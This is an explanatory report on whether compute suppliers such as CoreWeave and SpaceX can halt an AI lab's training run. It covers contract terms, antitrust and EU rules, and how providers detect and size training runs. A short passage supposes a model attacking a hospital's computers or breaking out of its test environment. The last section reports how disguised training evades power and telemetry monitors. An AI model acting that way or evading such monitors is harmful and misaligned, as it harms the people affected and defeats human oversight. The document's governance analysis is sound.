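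An official demand might also protect CoreWeave's income. OpenAI normally stops paying for service it doesn't receive during a suspension, but it must keep paying if an official order or demand results solely from its own breach of the agreement. A violation of the acceptable-use policy could count as such a breach, even though it cannot itself justify a suspension.

OpenAI would still own its checkpoints, so if the regulator's demand applied only to CoreWeave, OpenAI could try to resume the run elsewhere.

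### How typical are these contracts?

Both contracts are with one GPU cloud, CoreWeave, and there is little evidence about its other customers. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, an index of its filings, lists further master services agreements without naming the customers, and some entries may be the same contract filed twice. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces the data clause from one CoreWeave agreement, with wording close to Meta's. The clause lets CoreWeave access customer data only to provide the service or comply with the law, and requires it to help the customer export the data when the contract ends, which would make it easier to move a checkpoint. Law Insider also lists two agreements, both of which may be with OpenAI, that use the stricter wording in OpenAI's contract, under which CoreWeave has no right to assess the data.

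Less is public about several other large deals. According to Lockwood, Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, mainly through a master services agreement signed in February 2023. Microsoft also has a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion with IREN, a data-centre company. TechInformed's summary of IREN's filing covers the delivery schedule and a 20% prepayment for each batch of capacity, but includes no terms on suspension. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave, but the companies declined to disclose the precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

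The gap is much larger when measured in money. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in compute contracts for OpenAI. OpenAI's March and May 2025 deals with CoreWeave, worth about $16 billion together, are about 2% of that. For $688 billion of the total, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, no public document states whether anyone can cancel.

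Anthropic has disclosed more, but mostly about its own obligations. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can leave each of those three deals if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it. These terms do not show when a supplier could suspend service to Anthropic. The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing don't show this either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud service contract.

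The suppliers in these larger deals may have kept more rights than CoreWeave did. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have many other customers, so they could have refused a clause like section 9(c). But a lab that promises to pay for capacity even if it goes unused has a strong reason to demand that the supplier can't take the machines away.

The contracts that companies file may also be unrepresentative. When the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic, SpaceX cited the 90-day exit to justify not filing them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If other companies reason the same way, the contracts that suppliers can end most easily will be the least likely to become public.

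## Has a supplier claimed the right to take compute back on safety grounds?

When SpaceX rented its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The agreements are not public, and SpaceX's summary of them in its prospectus mentions no safety condition. The summary does describe a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, which SpaceX could use if it had safety concerns.

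### Musk's statement

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The deal was a surprise because Musk had been attacking Anthropic for months. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* reports that in February he accused the company of stealing training data and called its Claude models "misanthropic and evil".

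Musk said he had spent a lot of time the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn what they did to make sure Claude was good for humanity, and that they had impressed him. He wrote that he was then willing to lease Colossus 1, as SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus II. In a second post, he said that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

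The posts did not define harm or describe a procedure for judging it. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) presumed that Musk would decide for himself and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

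Musk's wording also doesn't clearly cover a training run that looks dangerous before the model has done anything. It refers to an AI that takes harmful actions, which would include a finished model that attacked a hospital's computers or a half-trained one that broke out of its test environment.

### The terms in the companies' filings

SpaceX's prospectus for its share sale, published two weeks after the announcement, disclosed the rent and the right to leave the deal. Musk and the two companies have since described the arrangement in several ways.

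| Description | Monthly rent | Earliest notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May 2026 | $1.25 billion | At any time | August 2026 |
| Musk on X, 28 May | Not given | After 180 days, or about November 2026 | About February 2027 |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June | $1.25 billion | After three months, or about August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | January 2027 for one agreement, March for the other | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

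Musk called the arrangement a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice "thereafter". Taken literally, the lease would last at least 270 days. He may have been adding the notice period to the initial three months, which would total about 180 days and match the amended prospectus. Reuters noted that when Musk posted this, SpaceX's filing did not mention a six-month lease. SpaceX added the three-month period on 1 June, according to *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026).

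The difference mattered to investors. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* compared a three-year contract worth $45 billion with a six-month one worth at most $7.5 billion.

SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) covers about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus II. SpaceX wrote that the structure of its agreements with Anthropic let it earn money from the machines while "still permitting reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives". Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, so it could take its checkpoints elsewhere if SpaceX ended the agreements.

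Cape Fear Advisors quotes the letter of 1 June in which SpaceX explained to the US securities regulator why it had not filed its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX wrote that if they ended, it could easily move the capacity to other customers, because frontier compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. Either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", and SpaceX said it had negotiated for the exit partly for this flexibility. SpaceX had an interest in making the exit sound easy, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the contracts.

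The prospectus gives only a short summary, so the full agreements could include an acceptable-use policy that allows immediate suspension, as CoreWeave's public terms do. But the 90-day exit does not look like a precaution designed for Anthropic, because SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 describes its cloud contracts as typically lasting three years and letting either party leave on 90 days' notice. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Google's contract with SpaceX has the same exit, available after 31 December 2026.

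Between May and October, the companies amended their agreements and signed new ones. Anthropic's prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors quotes it, gives a total of up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. All the machines should be available in December 2026, when the rent will reach about 2.5 times the June figure. The companies also set new initial periods, during which neither side can cancel. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August, so it had that right for less than three months before the new terms suspended it.

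### Musk's later remarks

Musk soon gave a different reason for wanting the machines back. On 28 May he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the deal's short term, and that he had told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the capacity "if compute gets super tight". He promised "a reasonable off-ramp", meaning Anthropic would have time to move its work. On 1 June he added that the two companies might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price, or that it might end.

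On 9 July, a user on X suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting off its compute. Musk replied that he had been wrong about the company and would never cut it off "in a way that hurt them badly, even as a competitor" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026).

That promise is hard to reconcile with the statement in May. Taking back hundreds of thousands of GPUs quickly enough to stop a dangerous project would hurt Anthropic badly. Musk may have meant only that he would not take them back to win a commercial contest, which would still allow a cut-off on safety grounds, but he did not say so.

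In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting computing capacity from SpaceX after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026). SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity running at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and roughly 10 more in 2027. If SpaceX builds at that pace, it will have less need for the capacity Anthropic rents.

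For now, SpaceX is freeing up compute for paying customers. In November, Udinmwen reported that Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs.

### Was it a real safety condition?

There is some reason to take Musk at his word. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that he remembered Musk as one of the people who warned loudly that AI was an existential threat. Musk also spoke to Anthropic's staff before he agreed to the lease, and he presented the condition as a rule for any AI company that rents from SpaceX.

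Musk didn't need a special clause to take compute back on safety grounds, because SpaceX could leave the agreement for any reason once the initial period was over. He can make that decision almost alone. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share sale, and its charter lets him choose a majority of the board.

But Musk had strong commercial reasons to make the deal and to present it well. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* describes chips whose capacity Grok's users had never filled, and a possible write-down of several billion dollars just before the share sale. Musk was also suing OpenAI's leaders, and the deal helped OpenAI's main competitor. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated before the rent was public that SpaceX would make more than $2.5 billion a year in cash profit, because it had already paid for the building and the chips.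 Musk also had to explain why he was renting the chips to a company he had called evil three months earlier, and a week of meetings and a right to take the machines back gave him a good explanation.

A competitor would have commercial reasons to want that right. If Grok needed more compute, SpaceX could take back the chips and slow a rival down at the same time. Gizmodo's explanations for the short lease were less flattering. It suggested that Musk might have wanted to show investors that renting out compute was a workable business, or to create the impression that SpaceX would soon need the chips for a big project of its own.

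The public evidence fits a commercial right better than a safety condition. Musk's later remarks were about scarcity, price and competition, not harm to humanity. SpaceX also agreed to put off its exit until 2027 as part of a much larger deal. A supplier relying on the exit to protect the public would have had good reason to refuse, although Musk may have come to trust Anthropic more by then. None of this proves that he was insincere in May, or that he would do nothing if Claude caused a disaster.

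Even if Musk was sincere, the safeguard would depend on his opinion of a competitor, and he went from calling Anthropic "evil" to being impressed by it in three months. Gene Munster, an investor at Deepwater Asset Management, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the remaining risk to Musk's habit of changing his mind. As a supplier, SpaceX has the same weakness as a founder-controlled lab, because nobody there could easily overrule Musk if he misjudged or ignored a danger at Anthropic.

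### Leaving without a reason as a safety tool

SpaceX can terminate for convenience, as AWS and Google Cloud can under the 30-day clauses in their standard terms. None of the three has to prove danger first, so SpaceX could act on a warning from a single engineer.

The same freedom makes the right easy to misuse. SpaceX could cite safety when it gave notice because it wanted the chips, a higher rent or a weaker competitor, or it could give notice over a safety concern and not say so, to avoid an argument. Either way, Anthropic and the public would struggle to work out the motive, and other labs would learn little about what kind of training a supplier will not tolerate.

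Taking compute back by giving notice is also slow. If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice halfway through a six-month training run, the notice would prevent none of the training. Halfway through a nine-month run, it would prevent only the last 45 days.

The initial periods lengthen the delay. If SpaceX had received evidence of danger on 5 December 2026, it would have had to wait until January to give notice under the first agreement and until March under the second. Anthropic could have kept the first group of machines for about four months and the second for almost six. A four-month run that began that day could have finished on schedule. If Claude were already harming people, the case Musk described, that wait would be far too long.

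SpaceX's agreements can end before much of Anthropic's other new capacity arrives (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*), so Anthropic might struggle to replace the machines during the notice period. But the loss might not affect training. Anthropic used Colossus 1 straight away to raise its customers' usage limits, according to The Next Web. If SpaceX took the machines back, Anthropic could lower those limits again and continue a dangerous run on another supplier's hardware.

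Threatening to give notice could work faster than giving it. SpaceX could tell Anthropic privately that it would give notice in January unless Anthropic paused a particular run and let outsiders test the model. Anthropic might agree within days to avoid losing machines that it rents for $3.1 billion a month. The threat would be believable if SpaceX could find new tenants as easily as it told the regulator it could, whether it wanted the pause and testing or more rent.

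## Does competition or contract law stop a provider from cutting off an AI lab?

Competition and contract law usually don't stop a provider from cutting off an AI lab if the contract lets the provider leave. A cloud provider that ends a contract on the agreed notice normally owes the lab nothing, even if the two companies compete. A provider that breaks the contract owes damages, and a court may order it to restore the lab's access. A provider also faces a serious risk under competition law if it dominates its market or agrees with other providers to refuse the same lab.

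### Damages for breaking the contract

In the United States and England, a lab that lost its machines through a provider's breach of contract could claim enough money to put it where it would have been if the provider had kept its promise. The main item is normally the extra cost of replacement machines. If a lab had six months left on a cluster at $50 million a month, and its only alternative cost $70 million a month, it could claim the $120 million difference plus the expense of moving.

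If the move delayed the lab's next model, the lost sales could be much larger, but they are harder to recover. Courts award only losses that the parties could foresee when they signed, a rule that comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 about a mill that stood idle because a carrier was late. A company that rents out training clusters can easily foresee that losing one would delay a model. But the lab would also have to prove its lost profits with reasonable certainty, which is difficult for an unfinished model. It also could not claim for losses it could reasonably have avoided, for example by continuing the run on machines it had been using for experiments. In any case, standard cloud terms exclude lost profits.

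### Court orders to restore service

Courts normally order a company to perform a contract only if damages would be inadequate, often because the goods are scarce. In 1975 a US appeals court ordered the oil company Amoco to keep supplying propane to Laclede Gas, because Laclede was unlikely to find another supplier willing to sign a similar long-term contract. An English judge stopped a supplier from cutting off a company's filling stations during the 1973 oil shortage. A lab could make the same argument about accelerators.

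A limit on damages can also help the lab get a court order. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal treated such a limit as a reason to keep a licence to an online marketplace running until arbitrators had decided the dispute. US courts are less consistent on this.

If a lab sues to restore service, a US federal court can issue a temporary order within days and a longer one that lasts until trial. To get the longer order, the lab has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. A provider with a clear contractual ground for cutting off service has a good argument that the lab is unlikely to win, and in 2021 a federal judge refused to make AWS restore service to the social network Parler. A provider without such a ground would have to rely on hardship and the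 public interest, where evidence that the model is dangerous would help its case. The judge would then have to assess a partly trained model within days, and the lab's engineers would probably testify that it was safe. The judge could compromise by ordering the provider to hand over the checkpoints but not to restart the run.

### Is a sincere belief in danger a defence?

A good motive generally does not excuse a breach of contract. Liability does not depend on fault, so a provider that breaches its contract by stopping service for an admirable reason owes the same basic damages as one that does so out of spite.

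The provider's sincerity matters more when the contract refers to its judgement. An honest mistake might be enough to justify a cutoff under CoreWeave's good-faith standard, but AWS's judgement must also be reasonable.

A provider's motive can also affect how much it pays in damages. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI removes the limits on liability for "willful misconduct". New York's highest court interpreted a similar phrase, "willful acts", in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). A software company had deliberately abandoned a contract for financial reasons, and the court upheld the contract's limit on damages because the company had not set out to harm the customer. If a court applied that reasoning to CoreWeave, an honest safety motive could save the company a lot of money, but that would depend on the governing law and the exact wording.

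Two general defences look weak. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise that conflicts with public policy, but they usually look for that policy in statutes and earlier decisions. A provider's defence would be much stronger if the run broke a law. Courts also excuse a company from a contract when an unexpected event destroys the basis of the deal. A provider would struggle to argue that a dangerous model was unexpected, because AI labs publish warnings about the risk.

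### One provider's refusal under US antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, leaves companies largely free to choose their customers, as long as they do not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that refused to supply dealers who sold below the prices it set.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the best-known exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen and had for years sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its smaller rival, even at full retail price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up sales and customer goodwill to weaken a competitor.

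In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court declined to extend that exception to a telephone company that gave rivals poor access to its network. It placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability, partly because forced sharing can discourage investment and judges are poorly suited to setting its terms. In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington State narrowed the exception further. It held that the exception applies only when a company ends a voluntary and profitable relationship, refuses something it still sells to similar customers, and has no conceivable purpose except to sacrifice profit now in order to exclude a competitor and earn more later.

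If Google cut off Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, it would be ending a profitable relationship and refusing capacity it still rented to others. A competition claim would then depend on Google's purpose and market power. A well-documented safety reason would probably defeat the claim, because harming Anthropic would no longer be the only conceivable purpose.

Giving up billions of dollars in rent would make Google's safety motive more believable, but it would also resemble the sacrifice in *Aspen Skiing*. Google would need records showing what evidence it had, who made the decision and whether it held its own models to the same standard. If it was training a Gemini model with the same dangerous behaviour, a jury might not believe that safety was the reason.

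Anthropic would also have to prove that Google had monopoly power, or came dangerously close to it. Courts in those western states usually look for a market share of about 65%, and even AWS, the largest cloud provider, has had around 30% of the worldwide cloud market. A lab could argue for a narrower market, such as clusters big enough to train a frontier model, but several companies rent those out. A successful claim would be expensive for the provider, because antitrust law triples the damages and a liability limit in the contract might not apply to them.

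### Abuse of dominance in the EU and UK

European law is stricter with dominant companies. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant chemical supplier had abused its position by refusing to sell a raw material to an Italian drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself. A dominant cloud company that cut off a lab after launching a rival model would be in a similar situation.

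In *Bronner* (1998), the same court made it hard for a company to demand access to a dominant rival's facilities unless they were indispensable. But its 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's software for cars, relaxed that requirement for platforms built for other companies to use. A public cloud arguably fits that description. Under the 2025 judgment, a platform's owner can still refuse access to protect the platform's security, which would help a cloud provider if a customer's model was attacking the provider's network.

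A provider would find it harder to justify a cutoff by citing a danger to the public. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to justify restricting sales of its cartridges by saying that competitors' nails were unsafe. An EU court rejected this defence in 1991, holding that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous. Britain had product-safety laws, and Hilti had not taken its concerns to the authorities. The EU now has an AI Office that supervises general-purpose models, so a lab could cite *Hilti* against a cloud provider that acted on its own. The provider would have a stronger defence if it had first reported the danger to the authorities and suspended service only while they considered it.

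These rules apply only to dominant companies. The EU presumes dominance at a 50% market share and rarely finds it below 40%, so it is unclear whether any cloud provider is dominant.

Britain's Competition Act contains a similar ban, and its courts generally follow the older EU judgments. The ban can affect a supplier that fears its customer's services will be misused. In 2013, for example, Barclays gave notice that it would close the account of Dahabshiil, which transfers money to Somalia, because it feared criminals might use such businesses to launder money or finance terrorism. The High Court ordered Barclays to keep the account open until trial, since Dahabshiil had an arguable case that the bank was abusing a dominant position. The companies later settled. The court made this order even though Barclays had a contractual right to close the account on notice, so a similar right might not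 protect a dominant cloud provider.

### An agreement among several providers

A lab can move its checkpoints to another supplier, so suppliers could stop a run much more effectively if they all agreed to refuse it. But US law treats such an agreement among competitors, known as a group boycott, far more severely than a refusal by one company.

A boycott can be illegal even if it serves a good cause. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the manufacturers argued that the copying was unlawful. In 1978 it rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts now treat some boycotts as automatically illegal, mainly those by companies that control something the target needs to compete, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. An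 agreement by the main cloud companies to deny a lab compute could well be automatically illegal.

The law allows several providers to reach the same decision separately. If an engineer sent the same warning to five cloud companies and each refused the lab after its own review, the identical refusals alone would not prove an agreement. But if the five discussed the warning on a call and then all refused, a court might infer an agreement. The companies could safely join in asking the government to stop the run, because US law protects joint petitions.

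A pending lawsuit tests how far this reasoning extends to AI safety. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

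The complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

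The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That may weaken their case, because the companies can describe much of what happened in September as a public request for government action. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies promised each other something. The case is less than three months old and has no public ruling yet.

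Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay. Huamani reports that Amodei asked the US government to mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. Altman took a different view, saying safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver.

Official guidance is one way to enable such discussions. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. They could issue a similar statement telling cloud companies that they may share evidence of a dangerous run if each then decides alone what to do. But guidance describes only what the agencies intend to enforce, so a lab or a group of subscribers could still sue. Congress could prevent such suits by passing an exemption.

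### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers in the EU a right to switch providers. A customer has to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has up to 30 days to complete the transition, during which it must keep the service running and help with the move. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months but must explain why. Afterwards, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

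Providers can currently charge customers for switching, but only what it costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 they cannot charge at all, including for transferring data out. This will make little difference to a lab moving a checkpoint, because transferring 12 terabytes costs only about $1,080 at a typical list price of $0.09 per gigabyte. A lab that leaves a fixed-term contract early may still have to pay a penalty, which can be far larger than the transfer fee.

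These rules help a customer that wants to leave. They do not require a provider to give two months' notice before terminating a contract, or to keep serving a lab during a transition the lab did not request. A lab given 30 days' notice could ask to switch providers, but it is unclear whether the request would extend a contract that was already ending.

Article 13 of the Act comes closer to limiting the provider. It covers terms that one business imposes on another about access to data, or about liability and termination in connection with data. Such a term is presumed unfair, and so not binding, if it lets the stronger party terminate at unreasonably short notice. Whether notice is too short depends partly on the customer's chance of finding a comparable service. An exception for "serious grounds" could cover a dangerous training run. A term is also presumed unfair if it stops a customer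 from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after termination. A European start-up could use that rule to recover its checkpoints, but it is less clear that a contract for renting accelerators counts as a contract about data.

The switching rules may not apply to the largest training clusters either. They cover computing that customers draw on demand from a shared pool, and a bare-metal cluster reserved for one lab for several years does not fit that definition well.

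### Investigations of the cloud market in the EU and UK

EU regulators are considering stricter rules for the largest cloud providers. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two examine whether AWS and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers, and the third examines whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing.

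On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that its preliminary answer was yes, although neither AWS nor Azure meets the usual numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs, entrenched customer bases and years of market leadership. The Commission also found that AI was increasing demand for cloud services and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large share of the increase.

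The final decisions are late. The Commission planned to adopt them in November, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not named AWS or Azure a gatekeeper, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would. Once named, the companies would have six months to comply. Fines for violations can reach 10% of global sales, or 20% for repeat offences (Stan, 2026). AWS objects that the Data Act already regulates cloud services.

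Gatekeeper status would not oblige AWS or Azure to keep serving a lab. The DMA requires fair terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks. Its limits on self-preferencing concern how a company ranks its own products, which has little to do with how it allocates scarce accelerators. It also bars disproportionate conditions for terminating a service, but that rule mainly protects users who want to leave. Its requirements on interoperability and moving data would help a lab continue a run elsewhere.

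The third investigation could change these duties. The Commission expects to report within 18 months of opening it, or by about May 2027, and the report should propose updates to the rules for cloud services, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*. If the new rules required providers to offer fair access to compute, cutting off a lab would be much riskier unless the rules included an exception for safety.

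Britain has moved more slowly. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded a cloud market investigation in July 2025, finding that competition was "not working well". According to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*, further investigations of AWS and Microsoft were expected. These would decide whether the companies have "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules for how they treat customers.

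The CMA has not opened such an investigation into cloud services. On 16 October 2026 it said that AWS and Microsoft had reduced switching fees but had to do more (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). It is keeping under review whether to open a full investigation (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). In November it asked developers how easily they could switch between clouds, with answers due by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

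The Competition and Markets Authority has proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. The case does not cover accelerator rental.

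## What can a provider see of the training run on its machines?

A cloud provider can usually recognise a very large training run and estimate its size, but it normally cannot see what the model is learning or how it behaves in tests. It therefore has to rely on the lab, or on someone with inside knowledge, to find out whether the run is dangerous.

### Signals available to a provider

How much a provider sees depends on the service it sells. On bare metal, the lab runs all the software and the provider runs only the building, the power and the network. On a managed service, the provider also runs some of the software, such as the program that assigns jobs to machines. With either service, the lab may use confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts or isolates data while it is being processed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it.

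| Signal | Bare metal | Managed service | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and bills | Visible | Visible | Still visible |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Visible | Visible | Still visible |
| Power draw | Visible | Visible | Still visible |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and destination visible | Volume, timing and destination visible | Still visible, except the contents |
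| Chip utilisation | Hard to collect | Visible | Partly hidden |
| Code, data and model parameters | Not visible in normal operation | Within technical reach, but usually off limits | Hidden |

Providers already collect much of this information. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often gather data on clusters and individual machines to understand customers' workloads and improve their service.

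Customers can falsify names, addresses and payment details, but few customers can afford a frontier cluster, so a provider can investigate each one closely. Billing records are much harder to falsify because the provider assigns the machines and counts the hours.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered an order for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network a strong sign of large-scale training. Labs now also serve customers from clusters of that size, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, so such an order is weaker evidence of training than it was.

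Power draw shows how hard the machines are working. It is also the main signal available to a landlord that supplies only the building.

Network traffic is probably the best clue on bare metal, because the provider still controls the network there. During a training run, the machines exchange large amounts of data with each other in a regular pattern and send little to the internet. Machines that serve a finished model constantly exchange traffic with its users. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic but not its volume, timing or destination.

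Chip utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity in use, tends to be steady during training and to vary when a model is answering customers. Providers can measure it with existing tools if they run some of the software, but Heim and colleagues rated it difficult to collect on bare metal.

Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code, data or parameters, and a contract may forbid it, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier to inspection.

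### Telling training from other uses

A well-known lab may tell its provider that it is training a model. The provider needs its own evidence when it cannot take the customer's word, for example when it wants to check that a lab has paused a run as promised.

Early attempts to recognise workloads automatically did well on clean data. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on more than 3,000 jobs that distinguished ten types of AI model with a reported accuracy of 95%. They warn that researchers had mostly run such test jobs themselves, and that a 5% error rate could be too high if a false alarm led to a report to a regulator.

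Three studies from 2026 also tested whether training could be disguised. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises for training and then retrained their classifier to recognise them. They tested how it handled unfamiliar disguises by leaving one type of disguise out of its training data at a time.

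*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured power from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. It made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Training stood out mainly because power dipped briefly when the chip updated the model's parameters in each step.

A provider could also look for training with a single power meter for a whole building. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a data centre whose chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which takes less power. Their method tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

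| Study | Chips tested together | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to 8 | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | Recognised 43–87% of the time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 97% accuracy | Recognised 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None (simulation) | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

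Disguising a run makes training less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against Kimpson and colleagues' method needed 93% more computation to train a small model to the same standard. That much extra computation could nearly double the length of a run for a lab that already struggles to find enough chips.

Even low error rates can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 jobs on its machines and 20 of them are training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so most of its alerts would be wrong. Kimpson and colleagues report a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, which would mean about three false alarms a day. By combining the results of many windows, they cut the rate to about 0.1% per run.

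Chip readings are less reliable on bare metal, where the customer controls the operating system. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not have this control. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that anyone who controls the software could forge the readings or replay old ones. A power meter avoids this problem because it belongs to the provider.

Other work can produce power readings similar to those of AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that power alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Kimpson and colleagues agree that an alarm shows only a rhythm like that of training, which some other programs share.

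None of the three studies used a real frontier cluster. Changes in training methods are also making classification harder. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. The chips that generate those attempts do much the same work as chips that run the model for customers, so only part of the cluster may look like it is training.

### Estimating the size of a run

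A provider can estimate the computation in a run by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time in seconds. For example, 100,000 accelerators that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The provider knows everything in this calculation except the utilisation, which it may have to guess on bare metal. At 20% the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁶, and at 60% it would be 4.7 × 10²⁶. These figures are upper limits for any single run, because the lab may have spent some of the time on experiments or on serving customers.

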